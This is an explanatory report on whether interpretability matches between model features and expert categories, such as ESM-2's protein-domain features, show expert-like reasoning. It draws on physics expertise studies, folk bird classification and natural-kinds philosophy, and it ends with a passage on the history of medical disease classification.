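# Whether a model that rediscovers expert categories reasons as experts do

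## What it means for a model to rediscover an expert category

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained machine-learning models. Such a model turns each input, such as a sentence, an X-ray or a protein sequence, into long lists of numbers, called its internal activity, and computes its output from them. The numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, but researchers often find patterns in them that line up with an expert category. This is a class that a profession uses to sort its cases, such as a part of speech, a diagnosis or a protein domain (a section of a protein with its own structure or function). The finding counts as a rediscovery if the model had no labels for the category.

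Protein biology offers a very clean example. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) examined ESM-2, a model that learned from protein sequences alone by guessing hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They found an internal pattern, numbered f/1503, that becomes active almost only on TonB-dependent receptor beta barrels, which are barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of certain bacteria. Swiss-Prot, a protein database reviewed by human curators, has a label for these proteins. The pattern scores 0.998 for agreement with that label, where 1 is perfect.

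Such a score is direct evidence only that ESM-2 represents these barrels, and even that conclusion needs other evidence. The score doesn't directly test whether the barrels are a real grouping in nature, whether ESM-2 relies on them when it predicts amino acids, or whether it reasons about them somewhat as a structural biologist would.

### How researchers measure a match

A feature is a direction or unit inside a model whose activity tracks some property of the input. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, but neurons tend to respond to several unrelated properties at once. In ESM-2, Simon and Zou found at most 46 neurons per layer that clearly matched a Swiss-Prot category, and these covered only 15 categories.

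They therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the model's activity on one amino acid, b is a fixed offset, each d is one feature's direction, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises feature activity, so most f values are zero on any given input. For ESM-2, the dictionary expanded 320 numbers per layer into 10,240 features. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot category, and the number of matched categories grew from 15 to 143.

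A probe starts with the category. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how researchers take labeled examples, record the model's activity on each, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activity. If the classifier does well on new examples, the activity probably contains information about the category. The probe learns from the experts' labels, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without them and researchers use them only afterwards, for comparison.

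A match is a measured overlap between a feature and an expert category. The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proteins, 50 are labeled "zinc finger", and a feature is active on 60 proteins, 45 of them zinc fingers. Precision is the share of those 60 proteins that are zinc fingers (45/60, or 0.75), and recall is the share of the 50 zinc fingers on which the feature is active (45/50, or 0.90). The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is about 0.82.

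Precision (the share of active cases that carry the label) = 45/60 = 0.75

Recall (the share of labelled cases on which the feature is active) = 45/50 = 0.90

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

F1 is low if either proportion is low, which stops a feature from scoring well by being active everywhere. This protection is weaker for common categories, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows how common the category is. A feature that is always on would score about 0.10 for these zinc fingers, but 0.67 for a category that covers half the cases.

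How well a feature matches an expert category also depends on how recall is counted. Feature f/7653 in ESM-2 is active at two positions in a domain called tyrosine recombinase and nowhere else in the test proteins, so its precision is perfect. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, and the feature's recall, counted amino acid by amino acid, is 0.011. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it, which is sensible because a biologist can recognise a domain from two telling positions. Recall then becomes 1.0, and F1 rises from about 0.02 to 1.0, although the model has not changed.

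### Four claims that a match might support

The conclusions that people draw from a match fall into four claims of rising strength:

1. The category is in the data. Its members share some pattern in the inputs that sets them apart.
2. The model represents the category. Its internal activity carries the distinction.
3. The model uses the category. Its outputs depend on that activity.
4. The model uses the category as an expert does. It draws similar conclusions from it, under similar conditions.

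A category can be in the data while the model has no feature for it. Simon and Zou showed this by shuffling the values within ESM-2's weights, which erased what the model had learned but left the protein sequences unchanged. They then trained new sparse autoencoders on the scrambled model. None of the resulting features matched any of the biological concepts they tested from Swiss-Prot. Hundreds of features did match individual types of amino acid, because the input identifies each amino acid and even a scrambled network tends to represent different inputs differently.

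Millière warns that because a probe trains on labels, it may learn the category on its own, from surface patterns or by memorising examples, and researchers may then credit the model with what the probe learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. A probe that does nearly as well on those is mostly memorising. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

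A model may also represent a category without using it. In a 2021 experiment that Millière cites, Elazar and colleagues removed information about properties such as part of speech from a language model's activity and measured how much its performance suffered. How easily a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the model depended on it. The same doubt applies to protein models, which use attention links to carry information from one position to another. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning for interpreting genetic variants, reports that in some parts of these models up to 63% of the strongest links join amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that this does not prove that the models rely on structure to make their predictions.

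To find out whether a model uses something it represents, researchers need a causal test, in which they change a feature or an input and check whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. Simon and Zou ran a small test of this kind on ESM-2. Collagen-like proteins have the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three of ESM-2's features are active at that interval. The researchers gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, then increased the activation of these periodic features at the visible glycine only. The model's predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well. When they did the same with features for glycine in general, only the prediction at the edited position changed. This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses the repeating pattern. However, Simon and Zou tested only glycine, which they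 chose because the effect is easy to measure. For the barrel feature f/1503, which has a near-perfect score, the evidence shows that ESM-2 represents the category but not that it uses it.

### How experts use their categories

Even a model that clearly uses a category may not use it as an expert would. The same is true of people, and the best-known evidence comes from physics teaching. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without working them out on paper. The doctoral students served as the experts, and the undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics.

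Experts sorted the problems into 8.4 piles on average and novices into 8.6, and both groups reproduced their piles closely on a second attempt. But novices grouped problems because they featured the same objects, such as rotating disks or blocks on inclined planes, while experts grouped them because the same law solved them, even when the pictured situations had little in common. Experts were also slower at first, taking 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for novices.

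In a second study, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which objects and laws varied separately, so two problems could both involve a spring but require different laws. One novice made a pile called "Conservation of Energy" containing two problems that were worded in terms of energy but required conservation of momentum to solve. The student used the expert's label but applied it based on the problems' wording rather than the law that solved them, so comparing names alone would have shown a match.

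Chi and colleagues then asked two experts and two novices to say everything they could about problems of various types. One novice mentioned conservation of energy when discussing inclined planes, but only to describe the situation. The experts described it as a method to use, and one of them also said when it applies. Much of the expertise seems to lie in connecting a category to a method and to the conditions under which the method works. Earlier research on medical diagnosis had suggested something similar.

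A model that responds to the right words may not reason as experts do. In the same study, when experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. The experts differed in what they inferred from those words, using the details of a problem to derive descriptions that appeared nowhere in the text, such as "no external forces" or a "before and after" situation.

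These were small studies, and the division between surface and depth is not entirely clean. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to judge whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on the underlying principle, but surface resemblance still clearly hurt their performance. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) describes the card-sorting method as notoriously difficult to replicate, and applies a version of it to GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from that year. Given 60 exam questions to sort by similarity of solution, the model grouped them by topics relevant to the solution. The paper's modest conclusion is that this sorting was "not novice-like".

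Deciding what "as an expert does" means is also difficult because experts do not reliably report how they reason. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discuss studies in which clinical psychologists made diagnoses from personality-test scores and stockbrokers rated shares. Both groups stated how heavily they relied on each indicator, and researchers compared these stated weights with the weights that best reproduced their actual judgments. The two differed seriously, though almost every study found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this correspondence to training, since clinicians learn formal rules about which indicators should count and could recite them before seeing any patients. Psychologists who regard such self-reports as valuable data strongly opposed Nisbett and Wilson's general pessimism about them.

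Experts also leave things out when they teach. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compares three experts' lessons on cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the neck, with a full list of its steps. On average, the experts omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. So a model whose features match the textbook may match what experts teach, which is only part of what they do. It is safer to judge the model against how an expert's answer changes when the case changes.

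### Rival explanations of a match

Suppose that a feature and an expert category do coincide. Expert-like reasoning would explain it, but so would several other things, alone or together.

- Real structure in the world. The cases fall into distinct groups, which philosophers call natural kinds, and very different learners will find them.
- Shared inputs or instruments. The model and the experts work from the same evidence and inherit the same distortions. Two nurses with the same faulty thermometer will agree about who has a fever.
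- Training on experts' writing or labels. The model learned the category from people who already had it.
- The researcher's search. Someone who compares thousands of features with hundreds of categories, and keeps the best pairs, will find some good ones.
- Chance. A feature can overlap with a category to some degree without any learning, especially if both are common.

These explanations do not apply equally to every model. ESM-2 was trained only on protein sequences, so expert writing is a poor explanation for its barrel feature. Real structure is a good explanation, since the barrel is a physical shape. Shared inputs are also possible, because biologists compare sequences too when they assign proteins to families. For the physics-sorting result, the order is nearly reversed. The exam questions came from one instructor's courses and were unlikely to be in GPT-5's training data in that form,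 but GPT-5 sorted them into topics that are chapter headings in many textbooks.

For each layer of ESM-2, Simon and Zou could make about 22 million comparisons between 10,240 features and 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, using five thresholds for calling a feature active. With that many comparisons, some features could match a concept by chance. To guard against this, they chose the best pairs on 25,000 proteins and scored them on another 25,000. This helps filter out coincidences that don't repeat, but it can't rule out a feature that tracks something regularly found alongside the category, because that will be present in the second set too.

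Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured both problems in image models. They compared features with human annotations of photographs, using dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. Sparse autoencoders with random weights matched the annotations better as the dictionary grew, simply because there were more features to choose from, so the researchers subtracted this random baseline from every score.

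They then tested whether the matched features followed the attribute itself. They used an image generator to edit pictures of birds so that only one attribute changed. For instance, a plain breast became spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stayed the same. A feature that tracks spots should switch on after this edit. Across the bird experiments, autoencoders with higher match scores tended to respond better to the edits. But in one common design, the match score kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. In a second set of photographs, where the edit removed an object from a busy scene, the relation between match score and response was close to zero or negative, depending on the matching method. Some of the larger autoencoders' gain in match score came from correlation with things that merely accompany the attribute.

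*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, methods including probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes testing any explanation against explicit alternatives.

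### How far a match should change one's mind

The comparison with alternatives can be put into numbers. All of those that follow are illustrative. Suppose that, before looking inside a model, a researcher gives a probability of 0.20 to the hypothesis that it uses some category as experts do. If the hypothesis is true, a match is very likely, say 0.95. If it is false, a match is still likely, say 0.70, because of the rival explanations. After finding a match, the probability that the model is expert-like is

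(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.19/0.75 ≈ 0.25

The researcher's probability has risen only from 0.20 to 0.25 because the likelihood ratio is small. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. The F1 score affects the ratio only to the extent that a higher score is harder to reach by the rival routes. Finding no match would have been more informative, cutting the probability to 0.04.

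One way to get more out of a match is to close off the rivals. If held-out data and a random baseline brought the 0.70 down to 0.30, the same match would raise the probability to 0.44. The other way is to run a causal test. Say that an expert-like model passes with probability 0.80 and any other model with probability 0.10. Starting from 0.25, a pass gives

(0.80 × 0.253) / (0.80 × 0.253 + 0.10 × 0.747) ≈ 0.73

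and a failure takes it down to about 0.07. The calculation assumes that the test result does not depend on the match once one knows whether the model is expert-like. This will be roughly true at best.

The result depends mostly on the 0.10 probability that a model would pass without using the category as an expert does, and not every causal test justifies a figure that low. Amplifying a feature and seeing the output change, as in the glycine experiment, shows that the model uses the feature. But a model that used the category as a novice does would also pass. If such models passed with probability 0.70, a success would raise the researcher's probability only from 0.25 to 0.28. The lower figure is justified when the expert's way of using the category and the likely alternatives predict different answers. Chi and colleagues' second set of physics problems met this condition because it included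 a pair that were identical except for the question at the end. Novices saw the two as the same problem, while physicists saw that they called for different laws.

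## New Guinea bird names and the argument from agreement

Long before anyone compared a model's features with expert categories, naturalists compared their own categories with those of people without scientific training. The best-known comparison is Ernst Mayr's. Mayr, an ornithologist who became one of the leading evolutionary biologists of the twentieth century, went to the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea in 1928 to collect birds. He wrote in *A Tenderfoot Explorer in New Guinea*, published in Natural History, that the men there were hunters more than farmers, and they knew the local birds well. Mayr lent them guns and recorded both the Latin name and the hunters' own name for the birds they shot.

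The final count was 137 species and 136 local names. Mayr said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that only two small green warblers shared a name. Hunters could also use the names to find particular species. When they came back with a rare bird they called *nieda*, Mayr asked for more *nieda*, and they brought more of the same species.

Mayr thought the hunters and the museum taxonomists had found the same gaps between species because the gaps are real. The biologist Jared Diamond reached the same conclusion in 1966 after working with the Fore, another New Guinea people. Ludwig reports in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* that 85% of 110 Fore bird categories corresponded perfectly to scientific ones.

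The reasoning has a simple form, which this report calls the argument from agreement:

1. Two groups classified the same things independently.
2. They arrived at nearly the same categories.
3. Independent classifiers would rarely agree so closely unless they were responding to the same divisions in nature.

Conclusion: the categories are real divisions in nature.

People can also make the argument from agreement about diseases that physicians in different countries recognise, patient groups that a clustering algorithm finds, or a neural network whose features match a textbook.

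### How much agreement there is

Mayr's figure is near the top of a wide range. The table adds results for other peoples, most of them from Ludwig. The figures for the Hanunóo of the Philippines come from Ludwig's *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*, and those for a Zapotec village in Mexico come from *Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds*.

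| People | Organisms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mayr's hosts, New Guinea | Birds | 136 names for 137 species |
| Fore, New Guinea | Birds | 85% of 110 categories match |
| Tzeltal Maya, Mexico | Animals | 44% to 92% of basic categories match, depending on the method |
| Tzeltal Maya, Mexico | Plants | 61% of basic categories match a species |
| Hanunóo, Philippines | Plants | over 1,800 categories for under 1,300 species |
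| Zapotec, San Miguel Tiltepec | Birds | 118 names for 209 species |

The Tzeltal animal figures depend heavily on the counting rule, as the score of a protein feature did. A name that covers three species fails if the standard is one name per species, but it may fit a genus exactly.

Mayr's count also has problems. In Web of Stories' *The natives*, a 1997 interview, Mayr describes giving hunters the names of the birds to look for. A species without its own name was therefore less likely to end up in the collection. Mayr was also sure that the right old man would have had a name for the last warbler. He may have been right, but if we blame every mismatch on somebody's ignorance, no mismatch can count against the argument.

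### What "real" might mean

The conclusion of the argument is that the categories are natural kinds, groupings that reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts such kinds with the class of round green things, which includes Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. We can infer a great deal about something from knowing that it is a dog, but nothing more about a member of that class than that it is round and green. Beyond this, philosophers disagree about what a natural kind is, and so about what agreement between classifiers would show.

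One traditional answer is that natural kinds have essences. An essence is a property, or set of properties, that all members of a kind have and nothing else has. For gold, it is atomic number 79. On this view, Mayr and the hunters agreed because their words referred to the same essences, even if they held different beliefs about the birds. Two people can similarly both refer to Shakespeare even if one of them is badly wrong about him. But species fit this view poorly, because their members vary genetically. Slater recounts in *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds* that T. E. Wilkerson, who defended essences, accepted that a biological kind might be much narrower than a species and might even have only one member. If Wilkerson is right, the agreement in New Guinea was not about natural kinds.

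Richard Boyd defined a natural kind by a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together, rather than by an essence. No single property is necessary for membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives interbreeding and camouflage as examples of such mechanisms. Camouflage keeps colouring fairly uniform because predators catch the animals that stand out. A hunter who recognises a bird by its song and a curator who recognises it by its bill would then be using different properties from the same cluster. Their agreement would be evidence that some mechanism holds those properties together, but it would not show which one. Critics of Boyd add that people partly decide by convention where one mechanism stops and another starts.

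Matthew Slater drops the mechanism and requires only stability. In a stable property cluster, some of the properties are a reliable but imperfect sign of the rest. Slater compares this to a clique of five friends, where anyone who sees three of them at the mall can expect the other two to be there.

Ludwig uses this idea to explain why people with very different interests often agree. Suppose that Itza' Maya farmers in Guatemala recognise jaguars by appearance, behaviour and ecological role (P, Q, R). Zoologists use appearance, behaviour, genes and ancestry (P, Q, S, T). A third person cares only about how likely the animal is to attack and what to do if it appears (U, V). If the cluster is stable, then

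(P, Q, R) ⇒ jaguar

(P, Q, S, T) ⇒ jaguar

(U, V) ⇒ jaguar

where the arrow means "makes very probable". All three end up with the same category, although the third person uses none of the properties that the other two use. This is a problem for the view that categories are only conventions. Shared conventions could explain why the farmers and the zoologists agree, since their lists overlap, but not why the third person agrees with them.

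Stability can also be local. The Tzeltal Maya have a category of mushrooms called *tsa' wakax*. These mushrooms are usually small, brownish, short-lived and inedible, and they grow in grassland between June and October. In the highlands of Chiapas, someone who notices a few of these traits can probably predict the others. Elsewhere the traits may not occur together, and mycologists have no matching category. Slater's account therefore allows a category to be informative where its users live even if no outsider shares it.

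John Dupré holds that living things can be divided in many ways that cut across each other, and that many of these divisions are real. A cook's categories, for example, reflect real differences in flavour and texture, even where they ignore ancestry. On this view, if two groups agree, they have probably found a real division and had similar reasons to care about it, but their agreement does not make it the only correct one. Laura Franklin-Hall gives agreement a larger role. She identifies natural kinds with the categories that would serve a wide range of inquirers, including some whose aims and abilities differ from ours. On her account, agreement is what one should look for, provided that the inquirers really do differ.

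Ian Hacking accepted that some classifications are more natural than others, but he doubted that "natural kind" named a single idea and thought philosophers used the term in too many incompatible ways for it to be useful. Slater replies that many competing theories can precede a better one, as they did in the early study of electricity, and suggests asking less of a theory of natural kinds. Ludwig (2017), in *Letting go of "Natural Kind"*, sides with Hacking and would replace the label with narrower questions: whether the category supports successful predictions, whether the cluster is stable, whether common causes explain it, and whether people with other aims would want the category too. These questions also seem more useful than asking whether a model's feature is a natural kind, because a feature can meet some of these criteria but not others.

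### Agreement through shared perception

The argument from agreement also assumes that the classifiers are independent. A classroom exercise by the anthropologist Brent Berlin shows why this is doubtful. Berlin would empty a basket of museum skins of brightly coloured Amazonian birds onto a table and ask a student to sort them. Ludwig reports that the piles always matched the groups recognised by ornithologists and by the Huambisa and Aguaruna, the Peruvian peoples who had collected the birds.

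Berlin saw this as evidence of real divisions in nature. But the students had no training and only dead birds to look at. If they could still reproduce the experts' groups, the agreement may come largely from how people see. The anthropologist Scott Atran concluded in 1981 that widely separated cultures arrive at similar groups because they apply the same mental processes to similar surroundings. Many unconnected cultures have the category "tree", for example, even though trees do not form a single evolutionary group. Another anthropologist, Eugene Hunn, suggested that people everywhere recognise trees because trees are useful everywhere, which would make the agreement a result of shared needs.

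Agreement between two classifiers can be much weaker evidence when they share the same eyes and habits of mind. Suppose that a classifier adopts a category with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. Finding that one classifier has adopted it multiplies the odds that the category is real by 0.8/0.1, or 8. A second, independent classifier multiplies them by 8 again, for a total of 64. Now suppose that the second classifier is so similar to the first that it adopts a category the first has adopted with probability 0.95 if the category is real and 0.90 if it is not. The second classifier then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for a total of about 8.4, so almost all the evidence comes from the first.

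Traditional taxonomists grouped organisms mostly by visible traits, whereas modern ones try to follow evolutionary descent, increasingly with the help of DNA. Atran wrote in 1993 that it would count in favour of shared perception if folk categories fit the traditional scheme better than the modern one, since common sense may then have been shaping the science.

Wilson and Kemp (2024) made such a comparison in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*. They used bird names from three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa, from an Australian island; Tlingit, from southeast Alaska; and Zapotec, from Oaxaca in Mexico. The names were about as general as "duck" or "pigeon" in English. For the scientific classification, they used two editions of the Clements checklist, a widely used list of the world's birds. The 1974 edition relied mainly on visible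 traits and behaviour, while the 2023 edition also reflects modern work on evolutionary descent.

Their first measure, which Hunn devised, scores a folk category zero if it exactly matches one branch of the scientific tree. If its members are spread over several branches, the score is the largest number of steps needed to reach the point where those branches meet. One Anindilyakwa category, *yukwurrijija*, covers the little eagle, the black falcon and two kites, but not the brown falcon. It scores 3 against the 1974 edition and 4 against the 2023 edition, where no single order contains all four birds.

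At least 70% of the categories in each language scored zero, a perfect match. For Tlingit, 76 of 86 categories matched the 1974 edition perfectly and 74 matched the 2023 edition. The choice of edition changed the scores of only nine Anindilyakwa, three Tlingit and three Zapotec categories, and not always in the same direction.

The researchers then tried to predict whether each pair of birds had the same name from the distance between them. They measured distance in four ways: in each edition of the checklist, in an evolutionary tree, and in eleven body measurements such as mass, beak length and tail length. The table gives a score called BIC, which falls as predictions become more accurate and rises as predictors are added, so lower is better. A difference of more than 10 is strong evidence, and scores are comparable only within a column.

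| Predictor of a shared name | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| Evolutionary tree | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The 1974 checklist was the best single predictor in all three languages. Adding body measurements improved the predictions by at least 46 points in each. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite share a name and have similar builds, but they belong to different families in the checklist. The model gave them a 0.39 probability of sharing a name from the checklist alone, and 0.66 with body measurements added.

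A more accurate picture of evolutionary descent predicted people's names worse. It should have predicted them better if the names followed descent directly. Even eleven body measurements, which leave out colour and song, predicted the names better than the evolutionary tree did. Shared perception explains this easily. Linnaeus and later taxonomists had the same eyes as everyone else, so their groups resembled folk groups, and the resemblance weakened when scientists began to rely on evidence that nobody can see.

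The bird categories can still be real. Most of them also matched the 2023 edition, so their support no longer comes only from people looking at birds. Relatives usually look alike, so perception is often a good guide to descent. It fails with quails and buttonquails, for example, which look similar but are not closely related. Agreement between two observers cannot reveal this kind of mistake, because both will make it.

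### Local distinctions that genetics supported

Folk categories sometimes reflect distinctions that scientists recognise only later. Wilson and Kemp note that the Iban people of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of marang tree, which Western botanists treated as one until a genetic study in 2022 supported the Iban distinction. Ludwig describes a similar case among the Irula of southern India, who recognised eight kinds of a grass where botanists listed seven species. DNA testing identified the eighth, *sunai pul*, as a separate species.

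These cases began as disagreements with science, but they are better evidence for real divisions than Berlin's piles of birds, because the Iban and the geneticists used methods that go wrong for different reasons. A resemblance between two trees can mislead someone judging by eye, but it doesn't affect a DNA test. When two such methods agree, a shared mistake is a poor explanation. Still, these are individual successes, and they don't show how often genetic tests would confirm a local distinction that botanists don't make.

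Ludwig takes a position between Berlin's and the view that all classifications are equally arbitrary. Nature contains many real patterns, and communities pick out those that matter to them. Sometimes nearly every criterion produces the same grouping. Jaguars differ from the other cats of the Americas in appearance, behaviour, ecology, genes and ancestry, so it is no surprise that both zoologists and indigenous peoples recognise them. When the criteria conflict, different communities can reasonably classify the same organisms differently.

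The Itza' Maya, for instance, put bats and birds in one category, *ch'iich'*. Besides flying, bats and birds share light bones, a fast metabolism, many of the same predators and a diet of fruit or insects, and both spread seeds. A zoologist might still call the category a mistake based on the ability to fly, but for someone who manages a forest, these similarities may matter more than the fact that bats are mammals. Other categories have members with little in common. The Tzeltal term *bol lu'* covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown, and hardly anything else follows from belonging to it.

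The Kalam of the New Guinea highlands do not group all birds together as ornithologists do. Their category *yakt* includes all birds except cassowaries, which are large and flightless. Ludwig reports that the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer explained this partly in social terms. For the Kalam, killing a cassowary is in many ways like killing a person. The hunter must not shed its blood while it is alive, and afterwards enters the same ritually dangerous state as someone who has killed a human. So people can identify species much as an ornithologist would and still group them into very different broader categories.

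Agreement about which animals belong together also does not show that people reason about them in the same way. In a 2002 study that Ludwig cites, Bailenson and colleagues compared how different groups draw conclusions about birds. Like Western bird experts, the Itza' used complex strategies, but they relied more on ecological relationships.

### The same argument about neural networks

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola apply a version of the argument from agreement to AI models. They propose that as models improve, their internal activity converges on a shared statistical picture of reality, even when they differ in design and learn from different kinds of data.

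Their main test compares models that learned from images with models that learned from text. They took pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many entries the two lists had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to produce lists that overlapped more with those of vision models. The overlap was still small, with a highest score of about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

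They also offered reasons why agreement should reflect reality. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, larger models are more likely to find one of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. These reasons serve the same purpose as Mayr's claim that hunters and taxonomists could hardly have agreed by accident. The researchers also acknowledged limits. Some of what is in an image can't be put into words, and AI developers may be pushing their systems in similar directions because they share tastes and tools.

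Later work has both strengthened and weakened the case. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris, 2025) presents a method for translating one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts, into another's. The method needs no examples of the same text embedded by both models. This would hardly be possible unless the two models arranged texts in similar ways.

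Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores by itself, so larger models may seem to converge when they do not. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of items between two models and measured how much similarity remained by chance, much like the random baselines for sparse autoencoders. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, even between image models and text models.

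There is some real agreement to explain, but the models are not very independent. People choose what to photograph, usually center it in the frame, and write captions using categories they already have. A vision model trained on such pictures and a language model trained on human writing can therefore agree for the same reason that Berlin's students agreed with ornithologists. Two language models are even less independent, since they often learn from many of the same web pages. Franklin-Hall's test requires inquirers with different aims and abilities, and these models differ much less than their number suggests.

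Dependence between models can be measured by their shared mistakes, since the structure of the world doesn't explain why two models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, the figure would be about 33%. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this may be due to faulty answer keys or to wrong options that would tempt anyone, but it is still hard to treat each model's answer as independent evidence.

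The black falcon suggests a better test. If a model trained on photographs grouped it with the kites, it would agree with Anindilyakwa speakers and with the 1974 checklist, which put falcons and kites in the same order. All three would be relying on how the birds look. A model trained only on bird DNA would be a far more independent check, and it would probably separate the falcon from the kites, given the evidence behind the 2023 checklist.

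## How medicine's disease categories changed

For most of medicine's history, physicians classified diseases mainly by symptoms, because symptoms were most of what they could observe in a living patient. They built large classifications, called nosologies, that students could learn and doctors in different countries could use. Physicians could agree on how to classify an illness, but many of the categories combined illnesses with different causes.

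### Diseases sorted like plants

In the seventeenth century, the English physician Thomas Sydenham advised his colleagues to classify diseases as carefully as botanists classify plants. He told them to put hypotheses aside, describe each disease with a portrait painter's accuracy, and separate its constant symptoms from those that vary with the patient's age and constitution (Nordenfelt, 2013, *Identification and Classification of Diseases*).

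According to *Eighteenth-Century Nosology and Its Survivors*, Sydenham kept to symptoms because he believed that human beings can perceive only the surfaces of bodies, and that the search for causes was therefore bound to fail. His friend John Locke, a philosopher and physician, argued that dissection only exposes another surface. Locke wrote that seeing whether the pores of the liver were round or square would bring no one closer to curing jaundice. Causal theories had also done patients very little good, whether they explained illness by four humours or by acid and alkali.

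François Boissier de Sauvages, a French physician interested in botany, built the system that Sydenham had recommended but never produced. His *Nosologia methodica* of 1763 has 10 classes, 44 orders, 315 genera and 2,400 species of disease, grouped by symptoms. Sauvages urged doctors to set theory aside and study patients, but he also relied heavily on books. *Sauvages' paperwork*, a study of his notebooks, finds that he developed his species through scholarly note-taking, rewriting and rearranging what physicians had published since antiquity.

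The system was very good for teaching. Sauvages compared it to a compass for young doctors, who left medical school with no useful theory and had to face many diseases. William Cullen said he created his nosology mainly for students. Johann Peter Frank, who thought such systems scientifically worthless, conceded that they made medical language intelligible "from pole to pole".

Sauvages didn't claim to know what caused his species of disease, but he wrongly assumed that a group of symptoms marked out a single disease. Poynter, in *Sydenham's Influence Abroad*, traces this assumption to Sydenham, who began to treat the symptoms he had collected as the disease itself. Nordenfelt adds that eighteenth-century theorists thought their categories were eternal and that their own task was to find and name them. Within a few decades, the study of lesions, or damage to organs and tissues, had made the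 traditional systems unusable.

### Pleurisy

Histories of medicine often describe a shift from defining diseases by their symptoms to defining them by lesions, and then by causes. The historian Adrian Wilson (2000), in *On the History of Disease-Concepts*, found that the shift from symptoms to lesions in pleurisy had begun some two thousand years before he expected and was never quite completed. He had guessed that it happened in the eighteenth or early nineteenth century.

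For the Hippocratic writers of the fifth century BC, *pleuritis* was pain in the side, usually with fever, cough and rapid breathing. The word covered a family of illnesses, and one text describes a pleuritis and then "another pleuritis" with the pain in a different place. From about 300 BC, anatomists based mainly in Alexandria redefined it by the part of the body affected. Herophilus placed it in the lung, and Erasistratus in the membrane that lines the ribs. By the second century AD, the leading medical writers had agreed that it was an inflammation of this membrane.

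The list of symptoms changed along with the definition. Physicians now expected a stabbing pain and difficulty in lying on the unaffected side, and Galen added a "hard" pulse, which he explained by the kind of tissue involved. In 1696, Giorgio Baglivi, an Italian physician who wanted to base medicine purely on bedside observation, called the hard pulse an almost infallible sign of pleurisy and presented this as a result of his own hospital observations. Wilson explains this by saying that Baglivi had absorbed Galen's doctrine so thoroughly that he felt the hard pulse he expected in his patients.

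Giambattista Morgagni tested the category of pleurisy in 1761, two years before Sauvages' large edition appeared. He started from the accepted symptoms, without assuming where the disease was located, and compared case after case with what he found in the body after death. Patients with the symptoms of pleurisy did not reliably have an inflamed membrane, and the supposed differences between pleurisy and peripneumony, an inflammation of the lungs, often did not hold in individual cases. He concluded that the two were one disease of the lungs, and that inflammation of the membrane was one of its many complications.

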